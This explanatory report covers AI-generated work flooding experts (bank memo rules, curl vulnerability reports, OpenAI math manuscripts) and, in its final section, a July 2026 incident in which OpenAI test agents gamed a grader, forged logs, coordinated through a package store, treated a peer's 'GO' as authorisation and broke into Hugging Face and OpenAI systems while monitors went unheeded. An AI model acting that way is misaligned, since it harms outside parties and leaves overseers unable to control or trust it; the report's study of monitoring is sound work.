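Suppose the loan officer distrusts an application because the owner's answers seemed rehearsed. The officer has to record a reason, so he or she writes one that is easier to defend, such as "Forecast growth is above 10 per cent." A rule based on that reason turns away sound companies that are growing fast and misses the next evasive owner. The officer could be more honest if the form accepted "something is wrong, but I can't say what". Although that entry can't be turned into a rule, it can be used to flag similar applications for a person to review.

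An expert may also hold back, since a good enough record could help to train a replacement.

Software companies ran into these problems in the 1980s when they built expert systems, programs that applied many if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, saw getting knowledge out of people as the bottleneck. Experts left out steps they no longer noticed, and each exception needed another rule that might interfere with existing ones.

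Maintaining rules was as much of a burden as acquiring them. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, one of the most successful expert systems, checked that customers' computer orders had all the right parts. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 changes a week for a single, well-defined task.

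Rejection records avoid part of the difficulty because the expert reacts to a draft instead of trying to recall everything in an interview, and the faults that actually occur in drafts come up first. A language model can also apply a loosely worded rule to a kind of covenant that the rule's author never considered, where an expert system would have needed another rule. But the model may apply such a rule differently on different days, and somebody still has to keep the rule up to date.

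No record covers a fault that nobody has yet refused. Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how often this will happen, the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next fault is of a new kind ≈ kinds of fault seen exactly once ÷ total faults recorded

If the bank has recorded 200 faults and 60 kinds have appeared only once, about 30 per cent of the next faults will be new to the library. The bank can calculate this only if officers log repeats as well as new faults. The estimate assumes that future work resembles past work, so it will be too low after the bank changes its AI model or starts a new type of lending. It also leaves out any faults that officers miss.

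### Outdated, wrong and empty compliance

Rules accumulate because adding one is easy and nobody is responsible for removing it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study of 1,867 software projects in which instruction files more than tripled in length over their lifetime and developers were less likely to delete older instructions.

Some of those instructions are no longer needed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged 118 agent failures, nearly all over six weeks, then replayed five with and without the rule or check added to prevent them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks, and in three of these the failure did not recur even without the fix. Only a check for out-of-date counts still made a difference.

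This suggests that, on the review date, the owner can run the test cases in the bank's record without the rule and consider deleting the rule if the agent passes. But three runs, the number in that study, are too few for an important rule, because an agent that still makes the mistake one time in five has a 51 per cent chance of passing all three.

A wrong rule is worse than an unnecessary one. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) added bad rules to a small model's instructions. A rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten cut accuracy from 80 per cent to 27 per cent, and a rule to write counts as words cut it from 90 per cent to zero. Rounding is sensible in a summary table, but the rule would do the same damage at the bank if an officer recorded it without saying where it applies.

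Correcting the agent in conversation may not undo the harm from a bad rule. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that had saved users' mistaken claims in their notes. When the user retracted a claim in conversation, one agent's failure rate on later tasks in the same field fell only from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent. Asking it to edit the notes brought the rate down to 30.3 per cent. The rule's owner should therefore change the record itself.

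Two good rules can also conflict, as when one officer wants memos under four pages and another wants every covenant explained in full. Unless somebody decides which rule takes priority, the agent will choose, perhaps differently each time.

Finally, an agent can satisfy a rule and miss its purpose. For each covenant in the parcel company's memo, it might write "Trigger: as defined in clause 14.2". The clause number is correct and the field is filled in, but the monitoring team still doesn't know when to run the test. The officer can forbid that phrase and then the next one, but the list of rules keeps growing. It is probably better to have an expert read a few approved memos in full, without the template, and judge only whether the monitoring team could use them.

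### Whether prohibitions are easier to specify

One answer to these objections is that rejection records don't need to capture everything an expert knows. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that saying what is wrong is fundamentally easier than saying what is best. The best level of detail in a memo depends on the reader, the loan and the time available, all of which affect one another. A reviewer can check for an error such as a false figure without considering any of them. Each prohibition removes some bad outputs and never readmits any. With enough prohibitions, Cheng argues, almost anything that remains will be acceptable.

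Cheng's main evidence is that models trained only with penalties for wrong answers did as well on mathematics benchmarks as models trained with standard methods that also reward right ones. Studies of written rules also provide some support. Kutomanov's review describes an experiment in which giving a model a second task hardly reduced its compliance with prohibitions, while compliance with requirements for the end of an answer fell most. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study in which prohibitions were the only rules that individually improved coding agents' performance.

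The evidence is weaker than it looks. Training adjusts a model over many examples with known answers, which is very different from giving it a list of 80 sentences. In the coding study, randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules that people had selected, so the content of the rules may not explain the improvement. A model's output also often complies with a prohibition by accident. For example, a formal memo will probably contain no exclamation marks even if the instruction to avoid them has no effect. Accidental compliance can't be relied on with rejection records, because they forbid things the agent has already shown a tendency to do.

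The argument that prohibitions leave only acceptable work also fails for many expert refusals. A blank page obeys the rules against false figures and disclosing secrets, but it isn't acceptable work. The fault in the lending example was an omission, and "never leave out the trigger" is the same rule as "always state the trigger". Some prohibitions, such as "Do not mislead the credit committee", also take as much judgement to check as any preference. Cheng accepts part of this, and would keep preferences for qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and tone.

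Prohibitions are therefore a good place for an organisation to start, particularly when a program can detect violations. A bank could soon have software that blocks every memo with a missing trigger or a total that doesn't add up. Its loan officers would see fewer careless drafts, but they would still have to decide whether to lend.

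## Flaw reports and proofs sent to outside experts

In 2026, AI agents sent free-software maintainers far more flaw reports, and mathematics referees far more proofs, than they could handle, although much of this work was correct. Maintainers and referees can't slow these agents down, as a bank can when its loan officers fall behind, because the agents belong to other people.

### From finding a flaw to releasing a repair

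Anyone can read, copy and change the code of open-source software. Each project has maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Much of the internet depends on these projects, so a security flaw in one can expose millions of computers.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source groups use its Mythos model to look for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) uses a public dashboard to track what happens to the findings, and different people handle each step.

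| Step | Who does it | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a possible flaw | Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reproduce it and judge whether it is real | Six outside security firms | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 confirmed |
| Report it after this review | The security firms | 1,862 |
| Report it without this review | Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Reply to the report | The project's maintainers | 3,635 |
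| Release a repair | The project's maintainers | 629 |
| Install the repair | Everyone who uses the software | unknown |

Work piles up before every step that people do. Even if the six firms did all their reviewing in the seven months after Glasswing began, they would need another two and a half years at that pace to review the remaining findings, which number roughly 28,000. Anthropic also says it has confirmed many flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

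The maintainers' share of the work is the hardest to see from outside. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes it for curl, a free data transfer tool that runs in billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg leads the project, and a security team of seven experienced maintainers handled its flaw reports. Several of them usually worked on each report, for a few hours to several days. If the report seemed to have merit, they questioned the sender, ran the sender's test code, agreed on how serious the flaw was and wrote a first fix.

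### How many flaws Glasswing has fixed

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, thinks the project has achieved little. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. The ledger lists another 4,866 as reported to maintainers but not fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Most of the other entries are duplicates (1,654) or findings that Anthropic withdrew (419).

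Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a repair, but only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Maintainers have therefore repaired 12 per cent of the reported flaws by the dashboard's count, or 4 per cent by the ledger's. Many of the reports were probably recent, because the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between early September and early November. Anthropic calls the number of repairs a lagging indicator for this reason.

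VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that match another of Anthropic's own findings. Their number rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, and VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Duplicates among Anthropic's own findings are less worrying for security, but they're no better for maintainers. Anthropic had already sent out many of them, so some maintainers spent time on the same flaw twice.

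Anthropic did not answer Poireault's questions before publication, but it had already conceded part of the criticism. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Its solution was OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project at its maintainers' request and sends them the results directly.

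VulnCheck correctly objects that this shifts validation to the maintainers. They may be quicker at it than an outside firm because they know the code, but unlike the firm, they also have to write the fixes.

Companies that own their code are coping better. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). A large company can assign more employees to repairs when reports increase. Anthropic's ledger doesn't include the repairs that Glasswing's partners make to their own products, so it understates what the project has achieved.

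### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

By mid-November 2026, public records worldwide had gained more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic (2026) reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, but that now amounts to about 1,400 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before.

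Attackers will use only 14 in every 1,000 reported flaws, but maintainers can't safely ignore the other reports without knowing which 14 those are, and finding out takes expert attention that they are short of.

Glasswing accounts for little of the increase. VulnCheck traced 442 of the year's public records, about 0.5 per cent, to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. At the general exploitation rate, the number would be about six. The difference could be due to chance, and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

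### False reports and true ones

Maintainers used to complain mostly about false reports. People would ask a chatbot to find a flaw in curl and submit whatever it invented. According to Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, invented reports have been "practically gone" since the spring, and curl's problem is now a high volume of good reports. All of the hundreds of reports in the months before that October post involved AI to some extent.

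Correct reports can take more time than incorrect ones. Suppose a maintainer needs two hours to assess a report and six more to repair a real fault. A batch of 45 reports would then take 120 hours if five were correct and 336 hours if 41 were.

Those are roughly the proportions in a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities that OSS Scanner sent to curl in a single email on 5 November. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts.

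| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Real fault, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a fault | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The other 44 reports show that the models are much better at finding faults than at judging which ones an attacker could exploit.

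This also helps to explain a number that VulnCheck finds suspicious. Anthropic says that 94.2 per cent of the findings its outside firms reviewed were "true positives", while curl accepted only 11 per cent of its batch as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's figure includes real faults that maintainers are unlikely to repair, for example because the affected code is rarely reachable. On a similarly broad definition, 41 of curl's 45 reports (91 per cent) were true positives. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so it would have accepted more of the same batch a year earlier.

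Many of the faults were theoretical. Users usually report faults that get in their way, while a model may try a sequence of options that nobody would ever use. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the faults were still unfixed, and the maintainers had not yet looked at 23 ordinary bugs that came with it.

Occasionally a report is urgent. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl would release a new version weeks early because of one serious flaw. The project had published only two others of that severity since 2021. The release also fixed 21 lesser vulnerabilities. A maintainer who had stopped reading reports in September might have missed the serious flaw.

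### How curl changed its rules

Until January 2026, curl paid a bounty for confirmed vulnerabilities. When an AI model can write a report in minutes, a bounty gives people a reason to send weak reports. If a confirmed flaw paid $500 and one report in 50 succeeded, each report would earn its sender $10 on average, which is too little to justify a day of research but enough to justify writing one prompt.

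Curl abolished its bounty and moved its security reports to GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake. From 1 March, reports went back to HackerOne, where only the security team could see them, but curl did not bring back the bounty.

Invented reports became rare soon afterwards, but it is hard to know how much the rule contributed, because models also improved over the same period. Anthropic says their scores on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. The number of reports also rose, even though curl no longer paid for them.

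In September 2025 the team was receiving three or four reports a week. In one week of October 2026 it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each report takes four hours of the team's time, the old rate would require about 14 hours a week. Ten a day would require 280 hours a week, which would occupy all seven maintainers full time and leave no time for repairs.

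In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), the curl team announced that from 26 October it would handle reports of low or medium severity on its public GitHub page and keep only more serious ones private. Over 90 per cent of recent submissions had been less serious than that. Stenberg admits that the change does not reduce the work per report, but hopes that more people will share it. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains how outsiders can follow each report and dispute the team's verdict.

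Attackers can also read these reports, which gives them somewhat longer to use a flaw before the fix is released. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws because key maintainers were close to their limit. The project also considered dismissing every low-severity report, but the international system for recording vulnerabilities has an appeals process, so someone else would register the real flaws anyway.

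Curl has also made it harder in other ways to pass work on to its maintainers. Its disclosure policy now asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words, since AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines even when the fault is simple. Curl also warns against pasting in long AI-generated explanations. Contributors may have at most two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not they used AI. Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their agents had written.

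The limit on open changes makes contributors stop and wait, as agents do in the first section's queueing model. A contributor with two unfinished changes has to complete one before sending a third, so the queue can't exceed twice the number of contributors. Curl can't use the same rule for vulnerability reports, because the third report might describe a serious flaw.

Senders can also limit how many reports reach maintainers by carefully checking findings first. Anthropic's direct reports are not limited in this way. Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have repaired 80 per cent of them. Cornelißen has an interest in praising this method, and a small project may choose easier cases.

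### What AI-written patches change

Many of Anthropic's reports to curl came with a suggested patch. A few of these patches were almost exactly what the maintainers needed, but more often somebody had to work through the long report and write the repair by hand. If models could write usable repairs too, the backlog might clear without this work.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, of the password company 1Password, tested this in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Few patches met this standard. Some blocked only part of the attack, while others added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

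Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Simple flaws should also be easier to repair. The researchers still conclude that patching needs supervision by engineers who know the code.

The time AI-written patches save therefore depends on how often they are right. Suppose a repair takes six hours by hand and checking an AI-written one takes an hour. If one patch in three is good enough and the maintainer rewrites the rest, the average is 1 + 2/3 × 6 = 5 hours, only an hour less than repairing by hand. If nine in ten are good enough, the average falls to 1.6 hours.

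This calculation assumes that the maintainer spots the bad patches. When the maintainer misses one, someone soon reports the flaw again. Stenberg says that as soon as curl publishes a fix, many researchers use their models to check it for omissions and to look for similar mistakes elsewhere.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians also received AI-generated work in bulk on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. It did so mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Each result took about as much computing as three hours of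 ChatGPT Pro, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

OpenAI had released ten results in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with more human involvement. People turned the model's arguments into manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote a computer-checkable version of every proof. About 45 per cent of the October papers had such a version, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

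OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because they contained errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Nobody could have read all 722 in a day, so the low number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the rest are correct. The ten August results filled 249 pages, or about 25 pages each. At that length, the roughly 400 October papers without a computer-checkable proof would come to about 10,000 pages. A referee checking two pages an hour, a reasonable speed for an unfamiliar proof, would need about two and a half years of full-time work, and no single referee knows all the fields involved.

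### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in enough detail for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic, so it rejects a proof broken by a sign error. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, the reader has to trust the kernel but not the author.

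People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, concerns even numbers and primes. Compare these two versions:

- For every even number n above 2, there are numbers p and q such that both are prime and p + q = n.
- For every even number n above 2, there are numbers p and q such that, if both are prime, p + q = n.

The first is the conjecture, which dates from 1742. The second looks similar but can be proved in one line by letting p be 4. Since 4 is not prime, the condition fails and the statement is true whatever q is. Lean would correctly accept this proof, because it proves the second version as written.

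Like the tests that agents relied on when translating Bun, a proof checker can compare work only with what somebody has written down. A referee therefore has to read the formal statement and any new definitions it uses. Reading that page or two may take an hour, instead of several days for the whole proof.

The kernel's certification also doesn't show whether a theorem matters. The kernel would certify both 1,234 + 5,678 = 6,912 and a result that mathematicians had sought for a century. Somebody has to decide which of the 372 results deserve a seminar, a place in a journal or a year of further work.

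A proof can also be correct without anyone understanding it. People can still use the theorem. For example, an engineer can rely on a proven limit on how fast an algorithm runs without knowing why it holds. But mathematicians also learn methods from proofs and use them on other problems, and they may learn very little from a long formal proof. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026).

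### The new rules at STOC

The Symposium on Theory of Computing, or STOC, is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. Its programme committee introduced experimental rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) sets out the rules:

- Nobody may submit more than five papers.
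- Every submission appears on a public list with its authors' names.
- Every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.

Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The committee wants to ration reviewers' attention and ensure that a person understands each paper, so it has no reason to care whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 conference had 1,665. If every paper gets three reviews, the conference needs about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400, but the community of experts has not doubled in a year.

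The limit of five papers per author may have prevented an even larger increase, but it applies to each author rather than to the total. If a joint paper counts towards the limit of everyone who wrote it, 1,200 people working in threes can submit at most 2,000 papers. If AI lets each of them write alone, they can submit 6,000. The limit also ignores quality, so a careful author can't submit a sixth good paper, while another author can submit five bad ones.

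The video may do more, because recording it takes time that agents can't easily replace. Authors who don't understand their own proof also risk revealing that in public. Someone could still read out an AI-written script, and a reviewer would find that hard to detect from a short recording. Live questions would be a better test, but they would also take up reviewers' time.

Other parts of the research world are setting limits too. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists a new cap at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. *How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) discusses a proposal from a group of theory faculty, who urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test how well the candidate understands them. If universities adopt this proposal, researchers will have less reason to produce papers in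 bulk, which could reduce the number sent to referees.

### What cheap checking leaves for the experts

In software, a rough equivalent of a Lean proof is a reproducer, a short program that a maintainer can run to see the reported fault happen. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a report, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. This helps explain why so few reports are invented any more.

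In the economic model of Catalini and colleagues, such checks lower the cost of verification by shortening the time it takes to find out whether a report or proof is correct. But a reproducer doesn't show whether an attacker could profit from the fault, just as Lean can't show whether a theorem is interesting. Once false reports and broken proofs are easy to reject, experts spend their time judging how important the correct ones are, and agents can produce those faster than experts can assess them.

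A true flaw report also creates work that a true theorem does not. Somebody has to fix the code, test the fix, publish a warning and release a new version. A checked theorem can go unread for years without causing harm.

This makes limits much safer for a conference than for a software project. Authors can submit a good paper elsewhere if STOC turns it away, but if Anthropic held back its reports until curl's maintainers had time for them, the flaws would stay in the software, where others could find them. Stenberg thinks somebody else with a capable model would probably have found the 45 problems anyway.

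## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

Agents that can find security flaws can also exploit them. In July 2026, during what OpenAI had planned as a routine test, about 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter statement on the same day.

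### How separate tests became one project

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off safeguards it uses for customers and let some agents run for days. It launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95 per cent of those in the attack ran on an unreleased research model OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

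OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents all installed software from the same internal package store, and some noticed traces of the others there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

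Impossible tasks led to much of this behaviour. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without using the flaw. They held back because they believed a grader would read their logs and reject a flag obtained that way. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool this grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not include a check of the logs, so the agents could already have gotten full marks.

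Some agents looked to Hugging Face for clues about the grader. On 10 July one agent found login credentials for the site exposed on the internet. The next day agents used stolen access and previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. METR found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in.

### Who noticed, and when

| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
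|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet during training | One team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package store until it failed | Staff discovered that somebody had gained administrator access, rebuilt the store and allowed tests to resume |
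| 8 July | Started a new message board | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers | A monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 20 July | Lost access as staff shut the tests down | Connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

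The monitoring tools raised alarms. On 27 June the responders recognised that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

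By early July, different people at OpenAI had seen the internet access, the message board and the stolen administrator rights, but nobody with the power to stop the tests seems to have connected these findings. The shutdown came 23 days after the June alert and about one day after the alert on 19 July.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, suddenly stopped running. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

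Hugging Face explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort through security signals. The software detected the attack by linking several signals, none of which was enough to reveal it alone. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

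### How three people investigated 1,300 transcripts

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, one transcript of three million tokens would take 150 hours to read. If that were the average length, the whole set would take one person about 100 working years.

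The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided. In each of twelve sweeps, the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people, and rated the examples from 1 to 5. Other agents then studied the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the rest. They wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, so the investigators could check only part of them by hand.

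Hugging Face had used the same approach on a smaller scale. Its agents analysed a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to help because the log was full of real attack commands, so the company ran a model on its own computers.

Random sampling was most useful for checking whether the evidence was complete. On their second visit to OpenAI, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their collection. Most of the relevant transcripts were evidently missing, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set. From a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

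The AI tools were much less reliable at reading. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third came across an agent that had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

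GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but could not rule that out.

In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the log to show a different command or result from the real one. The forgeries were meant to fool the grader, not people, and every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. But the automated search missed some known cases, and a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot.

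OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how agents later broke into OpenAI's own computers.

### What one agent's log leaves out

The average agent on the board posted about 50 text messages over five days, or roughly ten a day. Ten short entries a day in a package store might look like ordinary use or a harmless test. An observer would have to look at the whole store to see that 1,200 agents were holding a conversation. Files were easier to notice than messages because agents split them into about a million fragments.

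An agent's log also doesn't always show why the agent did something. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own test but would give the other agents information about the grader. A supervisor who read only one of these volunteers' logs might see a crash and blame unreliable software.

Approvals are misleading in a similar way. In two cases, the logs show an agent seeking approval, but no person gave it. In the first, which OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it had no permission to attack an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. In the second, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and logged that nobody did.

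One coordinating agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed its assignments on. The investigators found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that started with this coordinator. Someone checking those nine separately might have noticed odd behavior in each but missed the connection between them.

Checking agents individually would have caught much of this. Many agents wrote plainly that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI had not used the reviewing model it offers to customers in these tests, but later ran it on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against leaving agents unchecked than against checking them one at a time. But overseers need to look at the agents as a group to tell whether 700 of them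 have each gone wrong separately or are working together, and so whether stopping a few would help.

A few agents recognised the attack as wrong and refused to join, and they might have warned a person. But METR found only three to six agents that considered doing so, and none did. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A reporting channel would be easy to add, but most of the agents took part willingly and would have had little reason to use it.

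### Cheating that spreads

One agent justified joining the attack with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If agents reason like this, one agent's misconduct makes the others more likely to misbehave.

METR had AI tools label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools labelled 97 as hoping to learn about the grader, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help the others. The investigators did not check these labels closely. The labels suggest that the agents misbehaved together partly because they shared a mistaken belief and partly because they influenced one another.

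Influence of this kind raises the risk for the engineer with twelve agents. In an example with invented rates, each agent has a 2 per cent chance of cheating on a task. If the agents don't influence one another, the chance that at least half of them cheat is about one in 19 million. If they can all see each other's work, and each of the others has a 45 per cent chance of following once one cheats, the chance that at least half cheat rises to about 13 per cent. That figure includes the 22 per cent chance that any agent cheats in the first place.

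Copying also affects what the engineer can learn from a sample. Suppose 30 of 1,000 agents cheat, and the agents work in 100 teams of ten. To save time, the engineer checks five whole teams, or 50 agents.

| How the 30 cheats are spread | How the engineer picks 50 agents | Chance of finding at least one cheat |
|---|---|---|
| At random across the fleet | Five whole teams | 79% |
| Five in each of six teams | Five whole teams | 27% |
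| Five in each of six teams | At random across the fleet | 79% |

At the 45 per cent rate, if one agent in a team of ten started cheating, about four of the other nine would follow, making five cheats in all. Checking whole teams means the reviewer has to learn only five projects, but it is a poor way to look for behaviour that spreads within teams. Picking agents at random across the fleet solves that problem.

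A random sample describes the fleet only at the time the engineer takes it, so using it to estimate next week's risk assumes that agents will keep behaving as they did. On 11 July, participation in the Hugging Face attack rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent within hours. An accurate sample taken at dawn would have been badly out of date by the afternoon. The first few cases of a behaviour that agents can copy therefore deserve a much faster response than such a small number would otherwise warrant.

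Agents that cannot see one another's work have nothing to copy, but OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be in that position.

### Capping the size of a fleet

The management scholar Tom Davenport suggests that a person can follow fewer than ten agents, which is close to the limit of ten coding agents that the studies of drone operators implied for the engineer. A cap on agents per person would leave more attention for each agent and limit how far bad behaviour could spread, but it would do less to stop that behaviour from starting. In the example above, cutting the number of agents from twelve to nine lowers the chance that at least one starts behaving badly only from 22 to 17 per cent.

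Assigning one person to every ten agents would be expensive, since a test with 20,000 agents would need 2,000 supervisors. A single ratio also doesn't account for how much attention each agent's work needs.

A more serious problem is that a cap on agents per person doesn't limit how many agents can find one another. If 120 people each run ten agents on the same network, everyone respects the cap, but 1,200 agents can still make contact. OpenAI's agents were working on separate tasks when they made contact through a shared package store. A limit on how many agents can reach the same system would address this more directly. OpenAI has taken a step toward this by isolating its test environments and the services they use, but agents found ways around the previous barriers.

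### Monitoring the group

OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company now requires such monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

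Most of this monitoring still looks at agents individually. The group-level part is a planned set of escalation triggers, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Hugging Face's detection system shows why combining signals matters. Twenty alerts from unrelated tasks may be noise, but 20 within an hour about the same package store probably have a common cause.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so it was testing them on a case it already understood. An unfamiliar kind of coordination would be harder to recognise. The monitors also depend on models writing down their reasoning in a form others can follow, and the monitors may treat misconduct as acceptable, as the investigators' tools did.

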